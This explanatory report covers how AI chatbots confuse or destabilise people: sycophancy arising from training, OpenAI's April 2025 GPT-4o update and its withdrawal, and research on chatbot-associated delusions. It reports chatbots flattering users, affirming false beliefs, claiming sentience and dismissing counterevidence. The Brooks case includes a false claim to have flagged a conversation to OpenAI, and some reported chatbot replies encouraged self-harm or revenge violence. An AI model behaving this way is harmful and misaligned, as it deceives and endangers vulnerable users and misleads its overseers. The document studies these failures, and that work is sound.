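# How AI systems can confuse or destabilise people at scale

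## What does it mean for AI to confuse or destabilise people at scale?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write, speak and make pictures for a very large public, and some of what they produce leaves people worse informed or less mentally steady. Confusion means that people come to hold more false beliefs or grow less able to tell what is true. Destabilisation goes further, and means a loss of mental balance in a person or, in a society, a loss of the trust that lets people act on a common set of facts. The same technology can cause both kinds of destabilisation, although most of the evidence on individuals comes from psychiatry and most of the evidence on societies comes from research on media and politics.

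Nearly all of these systems are built on a language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from an enormous body of text and writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a word. A chatbot is a product that lets people converse with a language model. Before each reply, the model processes the earlier messages, called its context, so what a user wrote an hour ago affects what the chatbot writes now. Prediction alone does not check whether a sentence is true, so a chatbot can be fluent and wrong. It can also show sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, validate or flatter users whether or not they are right.

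A delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly against clear contrary evidence. If a chatbot gives someone the wrong departure time and he misses his train, his false belief isn't a delusion, because he drops it on reaching the platform. It would be a delusion if he thought the timetable carried coded messages for him and took every denial as part of the code. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, which may include delusions, hallucinations (seeing or hearing things that are not there) and disorganised thought. Mania is a period of abnormally elated or irritable mood that lasts days or weeks, with racing thoughts, little need for sleep and often grandiose plans. Severe mania can include delusions. Newspapers tend to use "AI psychosis" for delusions that arise or grow during chatbot use. "AI-associated delusions" is a safer name, since it leaves open whether the person has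 the other features of psychosis and whether the chatbot caused anything.

Synthetic media are images, audio, video or text that an AI system has made or altered. Most are harmless, but some can deceive people, such as a video of a minister giving a speech she never gave, or a thousand eyewitness accounts of an event that did not happen.

### Two routes, by accident or by design

AI can harm people through private conversations with a chatbot or through content that circulates in public. In a private conversation, the system adapts to one user, sometimes over weeks, and tends to agree with them. Usually nobody else reads the exchange, so a false idea may go unchallenged, whereas some readers of a false public story will object to it. But public content also affects people who have never used a chatbot, and it can do damage even when nobody believes it, if it teaches people to doubt what is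 genuine.

The harm can be accidental or deliberate. A chatbot may encourage a delusion because its developers rewarded agreeable answers, or because a fraudster set it up to win a lonely person's trust. False news may come from a model's errors or from a government's propaganda office.

The line between accident and design is less sharp than these examples suggest. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) offers a way to draw it, using a decision tree to sort society-wide harms from AI by who is accountable for them. The first branch depends on whether a unified group, such as a company, bears primary responsibility for the technology. If no group does, accountability is spread across many creators, as in a tragedy of the commons. If one does, the later branches depend on whether its members foresaw a major effect on society, whether they foresaw a substantial risk, whether they intended harm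 and, if so, whether they were acting for a state.

Critch and Russell use the term wilful indifference for a category between honest mistakes and attacks, in which a company lets harm happen as a side effect of seeking profit or influence. They name mental illness and misinformation among the harms that can arise this way. In their invented example, a firm's automated testing system finds that the firm gains users when it gets people to create problems for one another that only its tools can solve. Some employees object, but it never seems a convenient time to change a profitable strategy. An outside audit then finds nothing conclusive because nobody can make sense of the testing system. Under this classification, an unchanged product can move from honest mistake to wilful indifference once its makers know about the harm and let it continue.

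### How a harm reaches scale

Critch and Russell distinguish harm to individuals from harm to a whole society, but they also count harm to individuals as societal once it is widespread enough. So a private conversation, like a piece of public content, can contribute to societal harm, and it can do so in at least three ways.

In the simplest sense of "at scale", a rare effect harms many people because so many use the system. Suppose, for illustration, that heavy chatbot use sets off a mental health crisis in one user in 100,000 over a year. A clinic with a few thousand patients would probably never see a case. A service with a million users would produce about ten, and a service with a billion users about 10,000. An effect too rare for an ordinary trial to detect can therefore still affect thousands of people. This is why the dispute over chatbots and mental health depends so much on how many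 people use them and how many of those users would have become ill anyway.

Harm can also reach scale because many people receive the same influence at the same time. Human advisers differ, so their errors partly cancel out, but a chatbot's errors may not, because millions of conversations draw on one model. A single change to that model alters all of them at once. In April 2025, for example, an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter its users. If four friends with the same complaint go to four unconnected advisers, each with a one-in-ten chance of telling them to quit their job, the chance that all four are told to quit is one in 10,000. If they all consult one chatbot with the same one-in-ten chance, and it gives them all the same answer, the chance is one in ten. The average number of people told to quit is the same in both cases, so a study that looked only at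 individuals would find no difference. Real chatbots vary their answers from user to user, so the true chance is somewhere in between.

The remaining way is damage to something that people share. Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 86 academic documents, selected from an initial 1,781, and grouped the large-scale risks they found into 13 categories. One is "information", meaning large-scale influence on how a society communicates and comes to know things. Another is "democracy", which includes the erosion of public trust in institutions. According to earlier work they cite, fake online content lowers trust overall, which may cause problems for a society without directly harming any one person. A witness with a genuine recording is less likely to be believed when viewers have learned to suspect all recordings, even if no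 one ever faked a picture of her. The review describes the literature without judging how plausible each risk is, so it shows that scholars take the loss of trust seriously, but not how large that loss is.

The European Union's AI Act, as Uuk and colleagues quote it, defines "systemic risk" partly by a model's reach and partly by its actual or foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. On its face, that definition is broad enough to cover both a surge of psychiatric crises and a collapse of trust in the news.

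### The Indulging Advice Bot

Critch and Russell illustrate their categories with short invented stories, two of which bear directly on confusion at scale. These two contain no data and describe no real product, but they show that a certain chain of events is coherent.

In a scenario called the Indulging Advice Bot, developers create a chatbot that helps people talk about the stresses of their personal lives. They test it for six months. The testers say it helps them a lot and almost never regret using it, so the developers release a free, open-source version that runs even without an internet connection. It spreads far more widely than expected, and more than half of all people aged 20 to 30 come to use it regularly. The bot often advises users to get some distance from whatever is stressing them, and many begin to think about leaving college or a job. Ordinarily the thought would pass,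 but their friends use the same bot and are thinking the same thing, which makes leaving feel socially comfortable. Whole groups of friends leave together, which harms public education and raises unemployment.

The fault in the story lies in the test, since the bot deceives nobody and no single piece of its advice is outrageous. The test did not recruit whole groups of friends, so it measured how a person responds to the bot alone and missed how they respond when five friends have heard the same thing. Statisticians call this problem interference, meaning that one participant's treatment changes another participant's outcome. A trial that assumes there is no interference gives the wrong answer for the population. A longer test with more testers would not have helped if they were still chosen one by one.

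As a remedy, Critch and Russell propose scope sensitivity, the principle that a system should behave differently, and usually more cautiously, depending on how many copies of it are running and where. In their example, a bot that persuades one person to spend a lunch break in New York's Central Park gives that person a relaxing walk, but a million copies that persuade a million people to go at once produce a terrible crowd. To avoid this, each copy would need at least a rough estimate of how many others exist. That would require some communication between copies, perhaps through human overseers who limit how widely a trial version spreads.

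A company that runs its chatbot on its own servers knows how many copies are running. The free bot in the story works offline, so it cannot count its other copies, and its makers cannot withdraw it. Even with that number, the developers would have to predict how people react to one another, which their test left out. A scope-sensitive adviser also raises an ethical problem. It might have to give one user second-best advice because of what it is telling everybody else, and it is far from clear that users would accept this if they knew. Critch and Russell also suggest that an AI system should predict its own effects and avoid significant ones outside its allotted domain. A bot that deals with personal stress, for example, would avoid significantly changing the unemployment rate. They conceded in 2023 that such methods were preliminary and that nobody had yet applied them to systems that work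 with language.

### The Cynical Email Helper

In the advice bot's case, the scale was unexpected. In the Cynical Email Helper, the company has a billion users from the start and expects a large effect, but it is wrong about the direction. Its new feature reads a user's email and drafts complete replies. Users often cannot see why a draft is worded as it is, so the company adds a private note of explanation. When Julia invites the user to a party at eight, the helper drafts a warm acceptance that asks whether arriving at nine would be all right. The note reminds the user of an earlier appointment with Kevin and adds that there is no need to mention Kevin to Julia, who might be jealous or offended.

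The helper learns from feedback, and each draft the user sends counts as a success. Notes that make the user a little nervous lead to more sent drafts than neutral notes, because a nervous user feels that the helper is guiding them through a delicate situation. So the helper learns to write more of these notes. Over the years, much of the population becomes anxious about writing to others and quicker to take offence, and plain speaking becomes rare. By the time everyone has noticed the pattern, many people have become too distrustful.

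Nobody at the company designed this. The system learned to increase the wrong quantity. A sent draft shows that the user accepted the suggestion, but the company treated it as a sign that the user was better off. Critch and Russell conclude that frequent use of a technology is not the same as benefiting from it. They warn that a system rewarded entirely through users' feedback may trick people into thinking it more helpful than it is. A system rewarded for use may create new problems that make people depend on it, which they call racketeering. The creators in the story end up wishing they had asked users how they felt about their email, separately from measuring how much they used the product.

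A further consequence is mostly implicit in the story. The warning that Julia might take offence is probably false at first, but it is much more likely to be true once millions of people have learned to take offence easily. The helper's cynicism brings about the behaviour that justifies it, so a user who checked its notes against experience would find them increasingly accurate. Switching the feature off would offer little protection, because the people the user writes to would still be using it.

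The stories depend on assumptions that could be wrong and that only observation can test. The email helper story works only if anxious users accept more suggestions than calm ones do, and if that difference persists for years without driving people away. The advice bot story works only if friends turn each other's passing thoughts into decisions.

### How experts rank these risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) compared such dangers with other AI risks by surveying experts between September and November 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. The panel had 272 members from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds. The panel considered 24 risks over the five years to 2030.

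False or misleading information ranked fifth by expected severity if governments and organisations carry on as they are, with a mean of 3.44 on a five-point scale. Three risks tied for first at 3.49, so the order among the top five means little. When the panellists each chose the three risks that concerned them most, 22.1% picked deliberate disinformation, surveillance and influence, and 21.6% picked the loss of consensus reality, in which personalised falsehoods leave people without a shared picture of the world. Only AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) and the centralisation of power (23.5%) were chosen more often.

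MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* includes treating an AI system as a person and becoming emotionally dependent on it under "overreliance and unsafe use", the item closest to the private route. That item ranked eighth as a concern but twentieth by severity. Part of the gap may come from who answered, because everyone could vote on concerns but panellists rated severity only for risks on which they claimed expertise. The severity scale may explain some of the rest, because its ten areas of harm included physical injury, financial loss and privacy but not mental illness. A delusion would count on this scale mainly if it led to injury, death or a financial loss. The scale did list a public's inability to discern facts, as an example of catastrophe.

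The panel's probabilities need similar care. On average, its members put the chance that false information would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 at 12.8%. But "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths, losses of more than 100 billion dollars or a breakdown of truth and trust, and at least one panellist reasoned largely from the cost of scams. The figure therefore does not estimate the chance that a population loses touch with reality. Saeri and colleagues also caution that their panellists have no track record as forecasters and that people who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may worry about them more than their peers do.

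## Why did ChatGPT begin to flatter its users in 2025?

ChatGPT and its competitors flattered people before 2025. In April of that year, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that made the flattery much worse, and withdrew it within days. The episode has something in common with the hypothetical email helper, which learned to make its users nervous because nervous users sent more drafts. OpenAI published two accounts of what it had rewarded and what it had overlooked.

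### How ratings can teach a model to flatter

To turn a language model that has only learned to predict text into an assistant, developers first train it on examples of good replies, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Most then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers people rated highly.

RLHF starts with raters, who compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. Developers use thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores any reply. In the usual form, the chance that a rater picks reply A over reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d is A's score minus B's. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. The chatbot then writes replies to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the chatbot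 so that high-scoring replies become more likely. If raters tended to pick replies that agreed with the user, the reward model gives agreement a higher score, and each round of training makes the chatbot a little more likely to agree.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this tilt in 15,000 pairs of replies that crowdworkers had compared for Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude. They had GPT-4 describe each pair by 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more empathetic, and used logistic regression to find which features predicted the crowdworkers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the strongest predictors, though no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also helped a reply, and it conflicts with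 matching the user's beliefs only when the user is wrong.

Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions and scored the replies with the reward model used to train Claude 2. A persuasive sycophantic reply outscored a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained the mistake usually outscored the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Each sycophantic reply was the best of 4,096 attempts, so these figures are for unusually skilled flattery. Human raters also tended to prefer truthful replies, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging other people's mistakes, and someone who holds the mistaken belief would probably like a correction less.

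Finished products behaved largely as this would predict. Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All five praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When users questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

### What else teaches a model to agree

Ratings may be less to blame than this suggests. Sharma and colleagues themselves noticed that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, and that optimising against the reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed up with three small open models whose developers had published a copy from every stage of training. They ran three sycophancy tests on each copy, which gave nine comparisons. In all nine, the model already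 had at least 92% of its later score before any training on preferences. That training raised the score in only four, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

In a test of flattering personal advice, for example, one of the models, OLMo 3, scored 52.9% after learning to predict text, 83.9% after supervised fine-tuning and 87.9% after preference training. Most of the rise came during fine-tuning, when the model learned to imitate example replies. But commercial models that had been through preference training wrote many of those examples, so OLMo 3 may have learned the raters' preferences indirectly. Yang and colleagues say that they cannot rule this out, and they warn that large commercial models may behave differently.

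Fine-tuning can make a model sycophantic even when nobody intends it to. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote the chatbot's replies in real conversations to sound warmer, while trying to keep the content the same, and fine-tuned five models on them, including GPT-4o. The warm models' error rates were on average 7.43 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap was 11 points when the user had stated a false belief, and 12.1 when the user had also made an emotional remark. The warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm a user's false belief.

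As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, blunt style. Those versions did about as well as the originals or better, so fine-tuning itself was not the cause. More likely, warmth and tact go together in human writing, and a model that learns one picks up some of the other. With one exception, the warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on those tests would have seen little wrong.

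The preference data seem to favour flattery less strongly when re-examined. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded replies on the basis that agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. In the Anthropic collection, the preferred reply was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, with the rest tied. Much of this lean towards agreement came from cases where agreement was appropriate.

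Of the three collections, Chatbot Arena most closely resembles ChatGPT's thumbs-up button, because people on this public website vote on replies to their own messages. Its votes also rewarded agreement most strongly. When a user there made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, the more agreeable reply led by 23.4 percentage points. In the Anthropic collection, whose raters were paid to imagine themselves as the user, it led by 3.4 points. In the third collection, which Meta's researchers say was designed to capture diverse values, the less agreeable reply had a slight lead.

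### The update of April 2025

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update to GPT-4o combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It suspected the combination more than any single change.

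OpenAI did not give its weights, but an example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs ratings count for a fifth of the total, the frank reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If they count for two fifths, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68. Giving more weight to a signal that was harmless at a low weight can therefore reverse a model's behaviour, even when the scores for each reply stay the same.

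Before launch, OpenAI tested the new version with offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, and a small A/B test, which gave the new version to some users and compared their reactions with everyone else's. The results of both looked good. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI says its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". The A/B test was also a weak check because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the model had just been trained to improve, so a flattering model would be expected to pass.

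Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who had talked to the model at length, said that it "felt" slightly off, though they worried more about tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI relied on its metrics over the testers' impressions.

The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees and found that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the model, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. The company overruled the team when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. In its own account, OpenAI mentions only that the users who tried the model liked it. The two accounts are compatible, because OpenAI lists usage patterns among the things its A/B tests measure.

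The release began on Thursday 24 April and was complete the next day. Users soon noticed the flattery. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a Bloomberg report that one user, posing as a person with an eating disorder, asked for affirmations in praise of hunger and got them. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

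ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first and shorter of OpenAI's two post-mortems. There, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily in future. In the second post-mortem, it promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B results look good.

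### The retirement of GPT-4o

The rollback removed the worst version of GPT-4o but kept the model, which many people were fond of. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, the complaints were so strong that the company brought it back for paying subscribers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a post quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* that the attachment felt "different and stronger" than attachment to earlier technology. He called the sudden removal a mistake.

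The company tried again on 29 January 2026, and on 13 February it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Business and education customers could still use it inside custom chatbots until 3 April. OpenAI (2026) gave two reasons: only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, and newer models now offered the warmth and creative help that its admirers had asked for. The share was small partly because OpenAI had made the model harder to use. Users had to pay at least $20 a month and pick it from a submenu for each new chat, according to To Vima, a Greek newspaper that carried a Wall Street Journal report on the decision. That 0.1% still amounted to about 100,000 people in an estimate by Fortune (2026), and perhaps several hundred thousand according to the Journal.

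The Journal's sources gave a reason that OpenAI's announcement had left out: officials said in internal meetings that they found GPT-4o's potential for harmful outcomes hard to contain and preferred to move people to safer models. If that is right, OpenAI still could not make the model safe enough nine months after the rollback.

Users protested under the slogan #keep4o, and a petition drew more than 20,000 signatures. Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, analysed nearly 1,500 posts on X from the first shutdown in August. Over a third described the chatbot as more than a tool, and 22% spoke of it as a companion, according to Free Press Journal. People who post about a shutdown are not typical users, so these shares are weak evidence of how ChatGPT's users as a whole saw it. Some protesters had practical complaints about lost creative work. Others objected to the successor's extra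 guardrails. Fortune reports that OpenAI had added these partly to discourage the kind of relationship these users had formed with GPT-4o. One user wrote in a Reddit post, quoted in TechRadar's *'I'm grieving'* (2026), that GPT-4o had been a "gateway into the world of AI".

The protests also raise a doubt about OpenAI's remedy. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than a thumbs-up if people come to regret flattery. But the protesters had used GPT-4o for months, some for more than a year, and were satisfied with it, so they would have counted as a success by that measure.

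### Did the pursuit of engagement cause it?

Critics argue more simply that flattery keeps people talking and OpenAI profits when they do. Lawyers for people who came to harm allege that the company put engagement before safety. Some reporting supports this view. The Decoder, citing the New York Times investigation, reports that daily and weekly return rates became the main measures of success under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) explains that the company also needed growth to justify its valuation and raise billions of dollars. People inside OpenAI credited GPT-4o with large jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025, according to The Decoder's summary of the Journal's report.

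The last point is weaker evidence than it seems, because GPT-4o also handled text, images and audio in a single model, and people may have come for its capabilities. The reported A/B result is better evidence because it compares versions of one product, but the flattering version also differed from the old one in memory and data.

OpenAI says it mistook users' short-term approval for a sign that they were benefiting. Its later conduct makes this somewhat more credible, since it withdrew a version that users had rated well and eventually retired a model that some of them were paying for. The open models also count against a purely commercial explanation. OLMo 3 is heavily sycophantic, even though its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, is a non-profit with no mass-market chatbot to promote. Sycophancy can therefore arise without an engagement motive, although Yang and colleagues note that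 developers gain from the extra use it brings while users bear most of the risk.

There is good evidence, most of it from OpenAI itself or from people who worked there, that the company judged a new version of ChatGPT partly by whether people came back, and that this allowed a flattering version to launch despite the doubts of its own staff. Nothing reported so far shows that OpenAI made ChatGPT flatter people in order to keep them. In Critch and Russell's terms, the launch looks like a mistake that borders on wilful indifference, because the company already knew of the risk. Only a company with a large live service could measure the incentive itself, by following users for months on two versions that differ only in sycophancy.

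### Sycophancy in the models of 2026

User feedback still shapes ChatGPT's tone. OpenAI said in its release notes that GPT-5.3 Instant, a 2026 model, directly reflects feedback on tone and conversational flow. Users can also now set how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot should be, and a warmer setting may make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, the preprint of their later paper, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) gave two open models a written instruction to be warm, without retraining them. When the user had stated a false belief, errors rose by up to 12 points in one model and 14 in the other. The effect was smaller and less consistent than with fine-tuning, and nobody has shown that ChatGPT's setting works the same way.

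Developers now also use AI judges in place of some human raters, but these judges can also reward flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a judge reward a small model for values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 training steps, the model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than an otherwise identical model whose judge gave those values less weight. They had picked values likely to have this effect. When they picked values at random, inappropriate agreement rose in some cases and fell in others.

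The largest effect in the Meta test came from giving a chatbot information about its user. Researchers sent 14 models 3,298 messages that invited a sycophantic reply, each aimed at one of 953 invented people, with and without a profile of that person. A matching profile placed just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. An earlier conversation with a quite different person also raised it, while a long stretch of neutral analytical text lowered it slightly, so the length of the context cannot explain the increase. OpenAI had said in 2025 that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Each model in the Meta test wrote only one reply to each new message, so the 6.97 points do not include any agreement that builds up over a conversation.

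## How does a conversation with a chatbot turn into a delusion?

In May 2025, a corporate recruiter near Toronto talked with ChatGPT for three weeks and became convinced that he had made a mathematical discovery on which the fate of the world depended. OpenAI had withdrawn its most flattering update to ChatGPT at the end of April, so that update alone cannot explain cases like his. A slight tendency to agree in each reply may greatly change what a person believes over thousands of replies, and researchers have begun to work out how from the transcripts.

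### Allan Brooks and the formula

*Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral* (Hill and Freedman, 2025), published in the New York Times, tells the story of Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter with no history of mental illness. Futurism reports that he had used ChatGPT for everyday things such as recipes and financial advice. Then his eight-year-old son asked him to watch a video about pi, and Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain pi further. The conversation took about 300 hours over 21 days, more than 14 hours a day, and ran to over a million words.

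During the conversation, Brooks came to believe he had found a new formula. According to DT Next, which carried a version of the article, he thought the formula could take down the internet and power a force-field vest and a levitation beam. He had doubts and asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether any of this was real. Each time, the chatbot reassured him. His health, work and family life suffered. He became convinced he was under surveillance and contacted cybersecurity agencies.

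Brooks broke free of the delusion with the help of a different chatbot, Google's Gemini (Fortune, 2025). Gemini was not replying to the previous three weeks of conversation, a million words that presented the formula as real. Afterwards Brooks felt betrayed and worried that he had an undiagnosed mental disorder. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later studied the whole transcript and found that ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks that it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI, according to Nolan (2025) in Fortune's Chinese edition.

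Brooks's belief may not strictly have been a delusion, because he kept looking for evidence against it and gave it up once he had some. But for three weeks he looked mainly in the conversation that had produced the belief.

### What 19 people's transcripts contain

Brooks later helped researchers find other people with similar experiences. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed the chat logs of 19 people who reported that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. They were recruited through a survey, referrals from journalists, and the Human Line Project, a non-profit support group. They had exchanged 391,562 messages with chatbots in 4,761 conversations, 81% of which were with GPT-4o.

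The team listed 28 behaviours to look for, such as a user expressing isolation or a chatbot dismissing counterevidence. There were too many messages to label by hand, so they had a Gemini model label each one, with the three previous messages as context. On a test sample of 560 messages, the model agreed with the majority of three human raters 77.9% of the time. Most of its errors were false positives. The raters rejected more than a third of the behaviours it flagged, so the rates that follow are more likely to be too high than too low.

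Signs of delusion appeared in more than 45% of all messages, and sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages (more than 80% elsewhere in the paper). Both categories are broad. Sycophancy includes restating what the user has just said. The chatbots did this in 36.3% of their messages, but good listeners do it too. The delusional category includes talk of awakening or machine consciousness.

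In the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, the chatbots gave the user or the user's ideas grand significance in 37.5% of their messages, and claimed or implied that they were sentient, meaning able to feel, in 21.2%. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of theirs. The chatbots often rephrased the user's idea, extended it, and then told the user that it was unique and had great implications. One user brought articles and the opinions of acquaintances as evidence against a belief that the chatbot was sentient. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that the discovery had put them in danger. Moore and colleagues had no comparison logs from people who came to no harm, so it is hard to say how unusual these rates are.

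The team also used a regression to predict how many messages remained after any given message, allowing for how far through the conversation it came. After a message expressing romantic interest, from the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. The rest of the conversation was also longer after claims of sentience or grand significance. Such messages may hold people's attention, or people who are already absorbed may both talk this way and stay longer. The correlation doesn't show which explanation is right.

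Two of the researchers read every message that the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 as suicidal and 82 as violent. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of the suicidal cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. They discouraged violence in only 16.7% of the violent cases. The paper gives two figures for how often they encouraged it, a third of the violent cases and 17%. In one exchange, a user who believed that a company had killed his AI girlfriend threatened to kill its staff, and the chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back and then take revenge. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging with a chatbot.

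These people volunteered because something had gone wrong, and the team left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. The study can therefore show what such conversations look like, but not how common they are. It includes no diagnoses. Much of its data also comes from a few people. One participant's logs supplied 31% of all the messages, while five participants shared only one conversation each.

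### A loop between two speakers

*Folie à deux* is a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) argues that a person and a chatbot can fall into something similar, called bidirectional belief amplification.

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his team did not invite him to lunch, and wonders whether they are trying to exclude him. A sycophantic reply treats the suspicion as reasonable. People tend to give extra weight to information that fits what they already think (confirmation bias), so he becomes a little surer and his next message is less tentative. The chatbot adapts to both that message and its own earlier sympathetic reply, and now responds as if his colleagues really are against him. He reads this as the opinion of a well-informed outsider, although much of it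 is his own suspicion, expressed more articulately.

Dohnány and colleagues tested the idea in 300 simulated conversations that began with this complaint about lunch. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played a user with a set level of paranoia. Another played the chatbot, in one of six characters that ranged from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. A third copy rated every message for paranoia from 1 to 10. When the chatbot's message was one point more paranoid, the user's next message was about 0.37 points more paranoid, after allowing for how paranoid the user had already been. The corresponding figure for the chatbot's response to the user was 0.45.

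No human took part, and the researchers had told some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia. The simulation therefore shows that a conversation between two language models can escalate in this way, but not whether people respond as the simulated users did.

### Separating the two directions

The competing explanation is that the chatbot only reflects a delusion the user was already developing. Radio and television have long supplied the content of delusions without necessarily causing them, and a user who was becoming ill might have followed the same course whatever the chatbot wrote. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) tried to distinguish the two explanations. It comes from largely the same team as the earlier study and again uses logs from 19 people, with a nearly identical number of messages, so it is a second analysis rather than an independent replication.

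They labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion. The chatbots did so in 28.6% of their messages and the users in 15.3%. The researchers then estimated four influences: chatbot on user, user on chatbot, and each speaker on their own later messages. In their model, each influence has a running total, z, which starts at zero in every new conversation. At each turn of the speaker under study,

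new z = e^−λ × (old z + number of new delusional messages)

where λ sets how fast the influence fades. The log-odds that the speaker's next message endorses a delusion are then α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not.) Here α is the speaker's starting tendency, z₁ comes from the other speaker's messages and z₂ from the speaker's own, and each β sets how much that total counts.

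In the published averages, the chatbot's next reply has about a 7% chance of endorsing a delusion when nothing delusional has come before, and about a 21% chance after one delusional message from the user. A delusional reply from the chatbot affects the user less, raising the chance that the user's next message is delusional from about 5% to 8%. But the user's influence fades faster, and after roughly two more turns the chatbot's influence is larger.

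Over whole conversations, the chatbot's influence on itself was the strongest of the four. This influence took about 2.5 turns to halve, so it built up over successive replies. After ten delusional replies in a row, those replies alone would put the chance of another at about 77%. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps the delusion going after a sharp push from the user. If they are right, sycophancy is only part of the problem, because a chatbot could also sustain a delusion just by staying consistent with what it had already written. That would fit Brooks's failed reality checks, since each reassurance he received gave the chatbot another earlier answer to stay consistent with.

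When the researchers removed the chatbot's influence on the user from their statistical model, it fitted the logs significantly worse (χ² = 2,988 with three degrees of freedom). This is evidence against the echo account, but it is weaker than it looks, because with about 181,000 user messages even a weak influence would pass such a test.

More seriously, the method detects only whether earlier messages help to predict later ones. If a man asks twenty questions in a row about his theory of time travel, he and the chatbot may both keep endorsing it simply because the subject hasn't changed, and the model would count that persistence as influence. The labelling may add to the problem, because the labelling model was given the three preceding messages each time, so a delusional message could have made it more likely to flag the next one. Mehta and colleagues accept that their results do not establish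 cause and that their labels contain errors. An experiment could provide better evidence of cause, but researchers cannot ethically try to make people delusional.

The analysis also leaves out the chatbots' refusals and corrections, so it doesn't show whether a good reply would have helped, only how long a bad one continues to have an effect.

### Context and memory

A chatbot tends to stay consistent with itself because its model continues the text already in the context. At the start of a conversation, the context holds little more than the developer's instructions and one question, and the natural continuation is a polite assistant's answer. After several hundred messages about a suppressed discovery, most of the context is the story of that discovery, and a reply that fits will tend to treat it as true. In the Times article on Brooks, Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at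 Anthropic, said that in long conversations chatbots can struggle to recognise that the conversation has become absurd and to correct course (summarised in Longreads, 2025).

Developers can easily miss this in testing. Dohnány and colleagues point out that safety tests often use short simulated conversations, whereas real ones can go on for days.

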